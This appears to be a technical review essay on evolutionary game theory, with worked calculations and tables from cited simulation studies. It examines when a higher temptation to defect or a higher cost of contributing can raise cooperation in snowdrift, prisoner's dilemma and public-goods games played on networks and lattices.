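Players compare total payoffs when α = 1 and average payoffs when α = 0. At α = 1, cooperators dominated at every temptation between 1 and 2. Cooperation declined steadily as α fell. At α = 0, cooperators practically died out once the temptation exceeded 1.2, much as they do on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

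As α fell at a temptation of 1.5, cooperation declined first among players with few neighbours and lasted longest in the hubs. A cooperating hub with fifty neighbours, half of them cooperators, has a total payoff of 25 and an average of 0.5. A defector whose two neighbours both cooperate has a total of 3 and an average of 1.5. At α = 0.1, the hub still has the higher payoff, 2.95 to 1.65, although nine tenths of the weight is on the average. At α = 0, the defector has the higher payoff, 1.5 to 0.5.

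Actions spread mainly from high-degree to low-degree players at every α above 0, and in the opposite direction at α = 0. When α was close to 0, cooperators occupied the hubs most of the time, but defectors often took over temporarily. Szolnoki and colleagues think these interruptions are the main reason cooperating hubs could no longer spread cooperation.

Using average payoffs removes the hub's advantage, but players still copy whoever earns more instead of choosing a best reply. However, the results for average payoffs come from the prisoner's dilemma. A direct check would be to run the snowdrift game on BA networks with average payoffs, varying r in steps of 0.01.

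### The same degrees with different links

In the 2006 simulations by Santos and colleagues, the two kinds of scale-free network had the same distribution of degrees but different outcomes. They attribute the difference to links between hubs, which are common in BA networks and let cooperating hubs support each other.

Nath and colleagues found that such links can also harm cooperation. They rewired a BA network by repeatedly removing two links and reconnecting the four players in different pairs, which kept each player's number of neighbours the same. To measure how strongly hubs were linked to hubs, they multiplied the degrees of the two players on each link, summed the products, and divided the total by the largest sum possible for those degrees.

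Cooperation was highest when this measure was between about 0.35 and 0.45. Cooperation was lower on networks with fewer links between hubs, and very few players cooperated at 0.99, where hubs were linked to each other as much as possible. With a temptation of 1.31, the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs also peaked at 0.4, and most hubs defected when the measure was high.

In a ten-player example, a cooperating hub is linked to a defecting hub and copies it with probability 0.21 when it compares their payoffs. Nath and colleagues rearranged the links so that the cooperating hub could no longer copy the defecting one, without changing the number of players or links. A link between hubs can therefore spread either cooperation or defection, depending on which hub is earning more when they compare payoffs.

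The two sets of results are compatible if some links between hubs help cooperation and too many hurt it. In Nath and colleagues' results, cooperation rises and falls as the network changes, not as the temptation to defect increases.

### Lattices and small-world networks

On a lattice, which has no hubs, imitation can keep cooperation below its level in a well-mixed population. Hauert and Doebeli reported this for the snowdrift game in 2004. The result was surprising because Martin Nowak and Robert May had shown in 1992 that a lattice can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. According to EvoLudo, cooperators in that game form compact clusters, which limit their contact with defectors.

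A simple calculation shows how a lattice can harm cooperators in the snowdrift game. In a well-mixed population, a rare cooperator earns 1 − r from each defector, while nearly everyone else earns nothing, so cooperation spreads at any r below 1. On a lattice, the cooperator competes with its own neighbours, and each of them earns 1 + r from it. With k neighbours, the cooperator earns k(1 − r), which is more than 1 + r only if

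r < (k − 1)/(k + 1)

This limit is 3/5 with four neighbours and 7/9 with eight. Above it, a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors around it, though a well-mixed population would still have 40% cooperators at r = 3/5 and 22% at r = 7/9. Larger clusters may do better or worse than a lone cooperator, so the formula is only a guide to where cooperators die out.

It works well for the ring with six neighbours per player, where it gives 5/7, the value above which Zhong and colleagues found no cooperators. They explained the lower limit of 1/7, below which everyone cooperates, by following the last defectors. A single defector among cooperators earns 1 + r on every link, more than any of its neighbours, so it never switches. But like a defecting hub, it becomes vulnerable once a neighbour copies it, because the two defectors earn nothing from each other. Below r = 1/7, every cooperator next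 to them then has a higher average payoff than they do, and both may switch to cooperation in the same round.

When Zhong and colleagues rewired the links at random, cooperation rose above the ring's level over much of the range of r but stayed below 1 − r over a wide range. Universal cooperation also became harder to reach. Their fitted formula implies that, with every link rewired, it required r below about 0.09. The standard deviation of the players' degrees predicted this limit, but the average distance between players and the number of triangles did not. None of their curves has a peak like the one on BA networks under best reply.

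Roca and colleagues argue that the lattice seemed to affect the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma differently because the studies used different update rules. Players in Nowak and May's prisoner's dilemma copied the most successful neighbour, while those in Hauert and Doebeli's snowdrift game followed the proportional rule. If the games themselves caused the difference, the lattice's effect would have to jump at S = 0, where one game turns into the other, even though the payoffs change smoothly there. When Roca and colleagues used the same rule for both games, the lattice increased cooperation at low temptation and reduced it at high temptation in both games.

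*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* concludes that complex networks generally raise cooperation in the snowdrift game too, and that Hauert and Doebeli's finding is limited in scope. Neither that conclusion nor their finding implies that cooperation rises with temptation. If a lattice raises cooperation at low temptation and lowers it at high temptation, cooperation must fall more steeply overall on the lattice than in a well-mixed population.

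### Small rises under deterministic copying

Under imitation, cooperation rises most clearly with temptation when players always copy their most successful neighbour. *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) simulated the prisoner's dilemma with this rule. Each player got 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection or from cooperating with a defector. The 10,000 players each had eight neighbours, either on a square lattice or on a random network. The table gives selected averages over 1,000 runs after about 100 rounds.

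| temptation | cooperation on the lattice | cooperation on the random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 94.5% | 91.4% |
| 1.15 | 88.2% | 63.5% |
| 1.30 | 90.3% | 43.4% |
| 1.40 | 82.4% | 21.1% |
| 1.50 | 90.1% | 7.1% |
| 1.60 | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.75 | 0.006% | 0.4% |

On the lattice, cooperation rises by almost eight percentage points when the temptation increases from 1.40 to 1.50. Chance can't plausibly explain this rise, because with 1,000 runs the standard errors of the two averages are below 0.2 percentage points.

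The rise seems to depend largely on ties between payoffs. A cooperator earns the number of its cooperating neighbours, m, while a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns nT. Changing T therefore changes which of them earns more only when T passes a fraction m/n, such as 4/3, 7/5 or 3/2. Consistent with this, cooperation on the lattice is identical at T = 1.80, 1.85, 1.90 and 1.95, which all lie between the successive fractions 7/4 and 2.

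But 1.40 is 7/5 and 1.50 is 3/2, so cooperators and defectors can tie at both values. At 1.35, 1.45 and 1.55, where they cannot tie, cooperation is 87.3%, 88.0% and 88.3%. Without the tied values, the eight-point rise shrinks to about one point. A rise of two points, from 88.2% at 1.15 to 90.3% at 1.30, involves no tie at either end.

Deterministic copying can therefore make cooperation rise slightly with temptation, but cooperation on the lattice never returns to the 94.5% it had at a temptation of 1. In the memory game on BA networks, by contrast, cooperation peaked above its level at low r. The lattice patterns were still changing when Segovia-Martin measured them, so the small rises might change in longer runs.

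At high temptation, cooperators' survival depends on a few resilient clusters. On the lattice, the smallest is a three-by-three block. Its centre earns 8, the middle player on each side earns 5, and the corners earn 3. The most successful defector next to an isolated block has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. When T is below 5/3, 3T is less than 5 and the block grows. Above 5/3, the block stops growing but survives, because all its members are linked to the centre, which still earns more than any nearby defector.

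On the random network, surviving cooperators usually form stars, each made of one cooperator and its eight cooperating neighbours. The centre earns 8, so its neighbours copy it rather than the defectors outside the star. Such stars rarely form from a random start, because other cooperators nearby raise the payoffs of the defectors around an incomplete star.

As the temptation rose from 1.60 to 1.75, the average number of stable clusters on the random network increased from 1.0 to 2.9 per run, and the number of cooperators rose from roughly 20 to 40 out of 10,000. Segovia-Martin argues that fewer stars can form at a higher temptation, which would imply a decrease. The increase is therefore unexplained, but cooperators still made up less than half a percent of the population.

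Results that depend on rare clusters can also change with population size. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009) points out that a larger population is more likely to start with at least one cluster that can resist defectors and grow. Patterns can also freeze. *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015), which studied the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma under deterministic copying, found that letting players move at random can unfreeze them and greatly increase cooperation. To show that the small rises don't depend on one set-up, someone would have to reproduce them with different population sizes, longer runs and temptations that avoid ties.

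### Paying hubs to cooperate

Imitation undermines both steps of Wang and colleagues' explanation for the BA networks. Cooperating hubs with high total payoffs have little reason to start defecting as r rises, and if one does defect, its small-degree neighbours copy it rather than cooperating in response.

Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) describe a similar pattern at the population level in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*. They found that when players have unequal numbers of neighbours, a population playing the prisoner's dilemma behaves as if it were playing a coordination game, in which players do best by matching each other. Cooperators and defectors can instead coexist on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

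The advice to encourage selfish actions therefore makes little sense for a scale-free network of imitators. Paying hubs to cooperate would work better there, since their neighbours would tend to copy them. If players instead chose their best replies in the snowdrift game, the same payment could reduce cooperation, as it can in the best-shot game.

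## Do public-goods games show the effect?

The effect cannot occur under best reply in the standard linear public-goods game, because a player's gain from contributing does not depend on what its neighbours do. In games where one contribution can replace another, players with few neighbours contribute when hubs defect, but a higher cost of contributing usually doesn't make more hubs defect. The clearest case of cooperation rising as the multiplication factor F falls is a lattice model without hubs, in which players choose between group games and pair games.

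### The linear game

On a network, a player with k neighbours plays in k + 1 groups, its own and its neighbours'. If it puts one unit into each, its gain from contributing is

F(1/G₁ + 1/G₂ + … + 1/Gₖ₊₁) − (k + 1)

where the Gs are the sizes of its groups. The other members' contributions add the same amount to the player's payoff whether or not it contributes, so they cancel. The player does better by contributing when F is above the harmonic mean of its group sizes, which is the number of groups divided by the sum in brackets.

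On a star with 99 leaves, the hub belongs to 99 groups of two and one group of 100, so it contributes only if F is above 2.02. Each leaf belongs to one group of two and one of 100, so it contributes only if F is above 3.92. If F is 3, the hub contributes and the leaves don't. If F then falls below 2.02, the hub stops contributing, and the leaves still don't contribute, because F is even further below their threshold. Lowering F therefore never increases the number of contributors, on this or any other network.

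Other versions of the linear game give the same result. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* distinguishes between contributing a fixed amount to each group and splitting a fixed total among the groups. Splitting the total divides the gain by k + 1 but doesn't change its sign. Memory makes no difference either, because a player with a fixed best reply stores that same reply in every round.

Hauert and McAvoy (2024) explain in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* that, in a population without network structure, one round of the linear game in a group of n is equivalent to playing a donation game with each of the other n − 1 members. In a donation game, a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit, so defecting saves the same amount whatever the other player does. In the snowdrift game, cooperating instead of defecting gains 1 − r against a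 defector but loses r against a cooperator, so a hub that switches strategy can change its neighbours' best replies.

*Collaboration in Social Networks* (2011) studies a linear game in which a contributor gives up some of its own payoff and each of its neighbours receives one unit. If the game is played only once, nobody contributes in equilibrium. If it is repeated, a player can base its contribution on what its neighbours did before, but a hub that defects might then lead its neighbours to defect too.

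Imitators also respond to their neighbours, which can let some contributors persist when F is below the group size. Wang and Su (2024), in *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, calculated when contributors tend to spread if payoffs have only a small influence on copying. On almost every network they examined, this happens once F exceeds a single critical value. On a large star, that value is 4. A contributing leaf gives two units, one to each of its groups, and gets F/2 back from the group it shares only with the hub. All the leaves benefit equally from the hub's group, so a contributing leaf earns more than a defecting one only if F/2 is greater than 2. With a single critical value, lowering F never helps contributors in this theory, but the theory does not cover imitators who respond strongly to payoffs.

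Hauert and McAvoy cite an earlier review that found no reports of linear public goods outside artificial experiments. In many real cases, the benefit of another contribution depends on how many people have already contributed. Studies such as *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) still use the linear form.

### When one contribution is enough

The best-shot game is the extreme case, because a second contribution adds nothing. Dall'Asta and colleagues suppose that the good is worth v to each player and costs c to provide, with c less than v. A player with no contributing neighbour gains v − c by contributing, and a player with a contributing neighbour saves c by not contributing. Both hold for any c between 0 and v, so raising the cost within this range changes nobody's best reply.

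In each equilibrium of this game, the contributors form a maximal independent set, meaning that no two of them are neighbours and every other player has at least one neighbour who contributes. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009), in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, note that the number of these sets generally grows exponentially with the number of players. They also report that when players can choose how much to give, the only stable equilibria are those in which each player gives the full amount or nothing.

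Even a network of twenty players can have dozens of equilibria. Dall'Asta and colleagues listed every equilibrium for example networks of this size, finding 128 on a network where everyone had four neighbours and 48 on a scale-free network. The equilibria average 6.1 contributors on the first network and 8.4 on the second. These averages are only a rough guide to how many players would contribute, because players don't reach all equilibria equally often.

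At high r, the snowdrift game has the same best replies as the best-shot game. For a player with k neighbours, this happens once r exceeds 1 − 1/k, because a single cooperating neighbour is then enough to make the player defect. When r exceeds this threshold for the player with the most neighbours, every player follows the best-shot rule.

Moraes (2021), in *A Note on the Pure Nash Equilibria for Evolutionary Games on Networks*, proved that the cooperators in every strict equilibrium then form a maximal independent set. When r is below 1/k, where k is the largest degree in the network, the defectors form a maximal independent set instead. In an example with eight players, the best-connected of whom has five neighbours, the same nine equilibria exist at every r above 0.8. At r = 2/3, only two of the 256 possible combinations of actions are strict equilibria.

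On a lattice with four neighbours per player, everyone follows the best-shot rule once r exceeds 0.75. On a BA network with a hub of 200 neighbours, this happens only above r = 0.995. But if the average degree is four, 80% of players have four neighbours or fewer, so they already follow the rule just above r = 0.75. As r rises from there to 0.995, some hubs still become more inclined to defect. Above 0.995, no player's rule changes and cooperation stays constant.

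### Who contributes, and when cost matters

Cimini and colleagues, who found that players with few neighbours contribute more often in the best-shot game, also derived an approximate formula for the share of contributors, ρ. On a random network with average degree m, it is

ρ = e^(−mρ)

The right-hand side is the probability that none of a player's neighbours contributes. The solution is about 30% when players have four neighbours on average and 20% when they have eight. The cost does not appear in the formula. The simulations matched the formula fairly well, with slightly fewer contributors.

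They also tested scale-free networks on which players with few neighbours were linked mainly to hubs, or mainly to each other. More players contributed when the links ran mainly to hubs, because hubs usually defected. This supports half of the explanation that Wang and colleagues gave for the memory game, that players with few neighbours cooperate when the hubs around them defect. The other half, that a higher cost turns hubs into defectors, does not hold in the best-shot game.

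Cost does matter if players have to decide without seeing what their neighbours do. Cimini and colleagues compare their results with an economic theory in which each player knows only its own degree and how common each degree is. A player with many neighbours can be fairly confident that one of them will contribute, so only players below a certain degree do. The cut-off, τ, is the smallest degree for which

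1 − (1 − q)^τ ≥ 1 − c

where q is the probability that a neighbour has degree τ or less, and c is the cost as a fraction of the good's value. Everyone below the cut-off contributes and everyone above it doesn't. The table applies this condition to a large BA network with an average degree of four. It is an illustration that treats neighbours' degrees as independent.

| cost | who contributes | share of all players |
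|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | players with two or three neighbours, and some with four | 70–80% |
| 0.3 | players with two neighbours, and some with three | 50–70% |
| 0.6 | some players with two neighbours | below 50% |

A higher c makes the condition easier to satisfy, so the cut-off can only fall, and cooperation falls with it. Defection by the hubs does not offset this, because they do not contribute at any of these costs.

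Imitation leads to a worse outcome. A contributor earns 1 − c, while a neighbour who relies on it earns 1, so players copy defectors until nobody contributes. The cost c affects only how quickly this happens. In Cimini's theoretical treatment, players may also copy a lower earner by mistake. Contributing spreads to everyone if the probability of this mistake exceeds c, and dies out if it is below c. Raising the cost can therefore end cooperation but cannot start it.

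### Counting contributors

Between the linear game and the best-shot game are public goods with diminishing returns, in which each further contribution adds less than the one before. Hauert and McAvoy model these by letting the multiplication factor fall steadily from F₁, when one member of the group contributes, to F_G, when all G do. A player then does better by contributing if the number of other contributors is below

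n* = (G − 1)(F₁ − G) / [2(F₁ − F_G)]

provided that neither universal contribution nor universal defection is an equilibrium. They describe this as a generalization of the snowdrift game to groups.

For example, suppose that in a group of five the factor is 8 with one contributor and drops by 1 with each further contributor. The first contribution raises everyone's share of the pool by 1.6, the second by 1.2 and the third by 0.8. Since a contribution costs 1, a player gains by contributing only if at most one other player does, which matches n* = 1.5. If the factor is 1.5 lower for every number of contributors, these increases fall to 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5. A player then gains by contributing only if nobody else does, and n* is 0.75.

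A stronger incentive to defect therefore changes the best reply here, as it does in the snowdrift game. But on a network where each player benefits from the contributions in its own neighbourhood, it mostly changes the behaviour of players other than hubs. A player responds to the number of contributors around it, and a hub nearly always has plenty. In the snowdrift game, a player responds to the share of cooperators among its neighbours, and a small change in r can change a hub's behaviour.

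The next table shows the difference on a large BA network with an average degree of four. Each row uses a different limit on how many neighbours can contribute before a player prefers to defect, and this limit falls as the incentive to defect grows. The figures are an unpublished illustration, again based on the assumption that neighbours are independent.

| a player contributes if | two-neighbour players who contribute | players with fifty neighbours who contribute | all players who contribute |
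|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than three neighbours do | 100% | almost none | 79% |
| fewer than two neighbours do | 84% | almost none | 63% |
| no neighbour does | 54% | almost none | 41% |

The hubs defect in every row, so a stronger incentive to defect has no effect on them. It affects the players with few neighbours, who keep cooperation high.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, simulated public-goods games on a Facebook network with 4,093 users and 88,234 links. Each player had a randomly drawn cost of investing, and invested if the benefit of one more investor in its neighbourhood covered that cost. The share of players who invested rose with each of two parameters that make investing more valuable, even when players had an incentive to free-ride on each other's investments.

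This is the ordinary relationship, in which cooperation rises as the incentive to defect weakens. However, the test was coarse, with only five values of one parameter and three of the other. Random costs could also have blurred any sudden changes in cooperation, just as differences between players' payoffs would in the snowdrift game.

### The snowdrift game in overlapping groups

Hubs become sensitive to cost again if they have to weigh many groups against each other. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) uses a group snowdrift game in which everyone gets b if at least one member shovels. If i members shovel, they split the cost c, and each of them gets b − c/i.

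In a single group, the best reply is again the best-shot rule. If no one else is shovelling, a player gains b − c by shovelling. If i others are already shovelling, joining them costs c/(i + 1) and brings no further benefit. The best reply is therefore the same for any c below b.

Each player may instead belong to several groups and have to take the same action in all of them, as in the linear game on a network. By cooperating, the player then gains b − c in each group with no other cooperator and loses c/(i + 1) in each group with i ≥ 1 other cooperators. A hub usually belongs to groups of both kinds, so a higher c can make it switch to defection.

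On a star, this brings the effect back. Almost all of the hub's groups contain just the hub and one leaf. If we ignore the one large group, the hub does better by cooperating when the share of cooperating leaves is below

(b − c)/(b − c/2)

This is exactly 1 − r in the two-player game. A leaf defects if the hub cooperates. If the hub defects, the leaf cooperates unless c is very close to b, because nobody else in the group it shares with the hub will shovel. The players therefore respond to each other almost exactly as they do in the two-player game, where average cooperation on the star rose with r. This is a calculation for one simple network, not a published result.

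The outcome is harder to predict on BA networks. With an average degree of four, every group has at least three members. A two-neighbour player's choice depends mostly on its own group, because the groups centred on hubs nearly always have other cooperators who share the cost. At almost any c, such a player will usually cooperate only if both of its neighbours defect. Hubs change their rule often as c rises. The effect requires many players whose rule stays fixed and a few well-connected players whose rule keeps changing, and the game seems to have both. But a player's choice also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and only a simulation with small steps in c could show whether cooperation rises.

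The response could even reverse in variants of the game where a group needs a minimum number of cooperators to complete the task. A player then does best to cooperate only if its contribution brings the group up to that minimum. If a hub defects and leaves the group two cooperators short, the others may do better by defecting too.

### Choosing between pairs and groups

In *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations*, Szolnoki and Chen (2021) found a range of F in which raising F destroys cooperation. Their players occupy a square lattice, each with four neighbours. Each player either cooperates or defects, and prefers either pair games ("alone" players) or group games ("together" players).

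Players with the "alone" attitude play a prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour, getting 1 for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator and 0 otherwise. Players with the "together" attitude play the linear public-goods game in groups that contain only together players, and play the prisoner's dilemma with any alone neighbours. Because the group game would otherwise give much higher payoffs, Szolnoki and Chen multiplied its payoffs by 0.266. Players can copy a neighbour's action and attitude separately.

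When everyone has to play the same game, cooperators survive in the prisoner's dilemma if T is below 1.0655, and in the rescaled group game if F is above 4.33. The following results are for a population with T at 1.03 and a free choice of attitude.

| F | outcome at T = 1.03 |
|---|---|
| below 3.57 | only alone players survive, and some of them cooperate |
| 3.57 to 3.92 | all four combinations of action and attitude coexist |
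| above 3.92 | everyone defects |
| much higher | only together players survive, and some of them cooperate |

Lowering F from 4 to 3.5 would therefore restore cooperation, although it makes defecting in the group game more attractive. In the middle range, a higher F did not raise the total share of cooperators, and the players' average income fell.

Competition between the two kinds of cooperator explains this. When F is low, together cooperators have little advantage over alone cooperators, and neither kind drives out the other. Alone cooperators can survive against defectors because T is low enough. Mixed areas of alone cooperators and alone defectors then gradually take over the areas held by together defectors, who gain no more from alone cooperators than alone defectors do.

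When F is higher, neighbouring together cooperators earn enough from each other to displace the alone cooperators. A straight border between a block of each type gives a rough estimate of where this starts. An alone cooperator at the border earns 4, one from each neighbour. A together cooperator there earns 1 from the pair game and F − 1 from each of four groups, or 1 + 1.064(F − 1) after rescaling. This is more than its alone neighbour earns when F is above about 3.82, which is inside the range where all four types coexist.

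The together cooperators, having won, then face the together defectors without the alone cooperators. Cooperators can survive in the group game only if F is above 4.33, so they die out. The alone cooperators are already gone, so only defectors remain. Szolnoki and Chen saw this in simulations that started with each type in a separate block. At F = 3.4, the alone players won and some of them kept cooperating. At a higher F, the together cooperators first spread by displacing the alone cooperators, then shrank as the together defectors invaded.

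Every player has four neighbours, so these results don't involve hubs. The overall pattern was the same without the rescaling. With the original payoffs and T at 1.02, all four types coexisted when F was between 2.16 and 2.28.

The result depends on players being able to choose between games. If all of them had to play the rescaled group game, cooperators would die out at both F = 3.5 and F = 4, and if all of them had to play the prisoner's dilemma, F would have no effect. In this model, raising F both weakens the incentive to defect within the group game and draws cooperators out of the prisoner's dilemma, where they were safer.

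## What other mechanisms let a stronger incentive to defect raise cooperation?

A stronger incentive to defect can raise cooperation without hubs, even among players who copy successful neighbours. When defectors spread faster, another group may replace them more easily. Total cooperation may then rise if that group cooperates, but it hardly changes if the group stays out of the game. Among mildly altruistic players, a higher temptation to defect can raise cooperation even without a network.

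### Feeding the predator

If players can refuse to play and take a small fixed payoff instead, then cooperators, defectors and those who stay out, called loners, form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Defectors beat cooperators by exploiting them. Loners beat defectors, who earn nothing from each other. Cooperators beat loners, because mutual cooperation earns more than staying out.

To see what happens when one strategy gets stronger, take a well-mixed population in which each strategy replaces the one it beats at a fixed rate. Let w_DC be the rate at which defectors replace cooperators, w_LD the rate at which loners replace defectors, and w_CL the rate at which cooperators replace loners. The number of defectors is steady when they gain as many players from the cooperators as they lose to the loners. The same condition for the other two strategies gives the balance that Szabó and Fáth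 describe:

defectors : cooperators : loners = w_CL : w_LD : w_DC

If all three replacement rates are equal, each strategy has a third of the population. If defectors then replace cooperators twice as fast, loners rise to a half, while cooperators and defectors each fall to a quarter. The defectors' share falls because fewer cooperators remain to replace loners, and the additional loners replace defectors. Szabó and Fáth mention a model election with three candidates, each of whom beats one of the others. When the media support one candidate, the rival who beats that candidate gains.

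In a finite population of this kind, chance eventually eliminates two of the strategies. Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014) report a "law of the weakest" in *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, where the strategy with the lowest replacement rate is the most likely to survive. Defectors who spread very fast are therefore unlikely to survive.

In this simple model, a stronger defector reduces cooperation when its predator is a loner, but can raise it when the predator also cooperates. For example, cooperators who punish defectors might beat them but lose to ordinary cooperators, who don't give up payoff to punish. If these punishers take the loners' place in the formula and defectors become twice as good at replacing ordinary cooperators, the two kinds of cooperator together rise from two thirds of the population to three quarters.

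*Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (2023) found this cycle in a public-goods game, where the share of punishing cooperators grew as the multiplication factor F fell. Szabó and Fáth describe a similar cycle in the prisoner's dilemma with tit-for-tat players, who start by cooperating and then copy their opponent's last move. A higher temptation led to fewer defectors and more tit-for-tat players. But tit-for-tat players defect against defectors, so the number of cooperative moves may have grown less than the number of tit-for-tat players.

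### Players who can stay out

In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, Szabó and Hauert (2002) simulated the cycle with loners. Two cooperators each got 1, two defectors each got 0, and a cooperator facing a defector got 0. If either player was a loner, both got 0.3. Every player had four neighbours, on either a square lattice or a random network, and tended to copy neighbours with higher payoffs.

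Loners died out when the temptation T was below about 1.03, because there were too few defectors for them to replace. Above that value, loners became more common and defectors less common as T rose, on both kinds of network, even though only defectors receive T. The formula gives the same reversal.

Cooperators did slightly better than the formula suggests. On the random network, their share rose a little as the temptation T increased from about 1.49 to 1.82. The increase is real, but it is in an average over many cycles, because the three strategies rise and fall in turn in this range. The swings also grow with T until one strategy dies out, so a population near the top of the range can easily lose all its cooperators. At T = 1.8, about 87% of runs with a million players and a random start ended with only loners and 13% with only defectors.

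*Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) also found that more players left the game as temptation rose. This at first reduced mainly the number of defectors, and later the number of cooperators. Alfinito and colleagues' players, who used memory instead of imitation, also opted out more as r rose.

*Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) studied the public-goods version. Each player on a square lattice could join a group with its four neighbours. Loners, who chose not to join, received 1, the same as the cost of contributing.

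| multiplication factor F | everyone must play | players may stay out |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | everyone defects | everyone is a loner |
| 2 to 4.53 | everyone defects | all three strategies coexist |
| 4.53 to 4.60 | cooperators and defectors coexist | all three strategies coexist |
| just above 4.60 | cooperators and defectors coexist | cooperators and defectors coexist |

Where all three strategies coexisted, the share of cooperators stayed "within narrow limits" while the shares of defectors and loners changed much more. As F fell towards 2, defectors disappeared and the population approached an even split between cooperators and loners. Nearly all participants then contributed, although each contributor got back less of its own contribution than at a higher F. So the share of cooperators can rise sharply among participants without rising sharply in the whole population.

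Defectors disappear because, by the formula, their share is proportional to the rate at which cooperators replace loners. This rate is close to zero when F is just above 2, because each member of a group of cooperators earns F − 1, barely more than the loners' payoff of 1.

In small populations, total cooperation can rise too. When F is just above 2, defectors are so rare that they may die out by chance. Cooperators then replace all the loners, and everyone contributes. But a defector who arrived later could exploit its neighbours and spread. If F falls below 2, even a group of only cooperators earns less than loners do, so cooperation ends.

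### Neutral populations

Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in neutral populations*, placed the members of two populations at random on a square lattice. Each player played a prisoner's dilemma only with neighbours from its own population, but it could copy any neighbour, taking on both that neighbour's action and its population membership.

Defectors in population A beat A's cooperators as usual, but they cannot exploit B's cooperators, who earn payoffs from each other and displace them. The same holds with A and B exchanged, so the four groups form a cycle in which A's defectors beat A's cooperators, who beat B's defectors, who beat B's cooperators, who beat A's defectors. Cooperators died out in a single population when the temptation T was above 1.037, but survived up to T = 2.85 when there were two populations with the same temptation.

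Szolnoki and Perc then held the temptation in A at 1.05 and raised it in B. Cooperation fell in B but rose in A, because B's defectors spread faster and A's cooperators take over their places. Across both populations, cooperation fell slightly as the temptation in B became very large. Even at a temptation of 100, B's cooperators survived by taking over places held by A's defectors.

Total cooperation rose in a test with three populations. When the temptation was 1.05 in all three, some defectors survived. When Szolnoki and Perc raised the temptation in the third population far enough, all defectors died out and that population's cooperators took over the whole lattice.

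They traced how this happened at a temptation of 1.8. The third population's defectors were the most aggressive, but they died out first because they advanced in thick, solid bands that cooperators from the other two populations could easily invade. At lower temptation, defectors advanced more raggedly and were harder to remove. If a few of the third population's cooperators had survived in an isolated patch, no defector was left that could exploit them. These cooperators then displaced the other populations' defectors, which were meanwhile displacing the cooperators in their own populations.

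The gain in total cooperation was small, because defectors were already rare before they disappeared. The takeover also requires a large lattice, because the aggressive defectors often eliminate all of their own population's cooperators before dying out, leaving no patch to expand.

### Two interacting lattices

A different kind of reversal can arise when players copy one set of neighbours and play with another. *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices* (Hauert and Szabó, 2025) studies this arrangement in the donation game. If the players are on a chessboard, each plays with its four nearest neighbours, which are on squares of the other colour, but copies only its diagonal neighbours, which are on squares of its own colour. The black and white squares thus form two lattices, and players on each play with those on the other but copy only those on their own.

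A lower cost of cooperating weakens the incentive to defect. The table shows the outcome for different ratios of this cost to the partner's benefit, at one level of noise in copying.

| cost divided by benefit | outcome |
|---|---|
| above 0.041 | everyone defects |
| 0.0074 to 0.041 | both lattices have the same share of cooperators |
| 0.0018 to 0.0074 | one lattice mostly cooperates and the other mostly defects |
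| below 0.0018 | usually one lattice cooperates fully and the other defects fully; occasionally everyone defects |

As the cost falls from 0.041, cooperation first rises on both lattices. Once about half of all players cooperate, the symmetry between the lattices breaks. As the cost falls further, gains in cooperation on one lattice roughly match losses on the other, so total cooperation stays near one half on average.

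But it becomes much less stable. Small patches in which players on both lattices defect keep forming by chance at the borders between regions with opposite patterns. A patch that exceeds a critical size spreads, and cooperation crashes on the lattice that had more of it. Small clusters in which players on both lattices cooperate can later invade the defecting area, but players on one lattice then start to exploit those on the other again. As the cost falls further, these crashes become rarer and larger, until one crash leaves a lattice with only one strategy.

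Chance then largely decides the outcome on the remaining lattice, because defectors there out-earn cooperators by only four times the cost. At a cost of 0.0018, a player comparing itself with a defector who has this advantage copies the defector with a probability of about 0.504, nearly a coin toss. Of two runs at this cost on lattices of a million players, one ended with everyone defecting and the other with one lattice cooperating fully.

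Raising the cost from below 0.0018 to 0.005 would therefore reduce the risk that cooperation disappears. Between about 0.003 and 0.0074, a higher cost also raises cooperation on the lattice that mostly defects, but lowers it on the other. Neither change clearly raises average cooperation.

Hauert and Szabó found that cooperation simply fell as the cost rose when players copied the same neighbours they played with, so the separation between playing and copying matters. They had also seen the crashes in an earlier model of two species that help each other but compete only with their own kind (Hauert and Szabó 2024, *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species*).

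### Mildly altruistic players

The mechanisms above work through imitation. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) instead analyses two players who reason about a single prisoner's dilemma. Each player values its own payoff plus α times its partner's, and knows the partner's α.

A higher temptation T gives a player more reason to defect against a cooperator. But it also gives an altruist more reason to cooperate with a defector, because the defector then receives T. Cooperating with a defector is worthwhile when

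α > (P − S)/(T − P)

and a higher T lowers this threshold. If α is above the threshold but below (T − R)/(R − S), the best reply to a defector is to cooperate and the best reply to a cooperator is to defect. Altruism has then turned the prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game.

This game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. Each cooperates with the probability that leaves its partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the probability depends on the partner's altruism. Hashidate shows that this probability rises with T if the partner's α is at most (P − S)/(R − S). The next table applies his formula to an example with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

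| temptation T | player cooperates if partner's α = 0.3 | player cooperates if partner's α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 8% | 100% |
| 5.0 | 15% | 67% |
| 5.5 | 18% | 56% |

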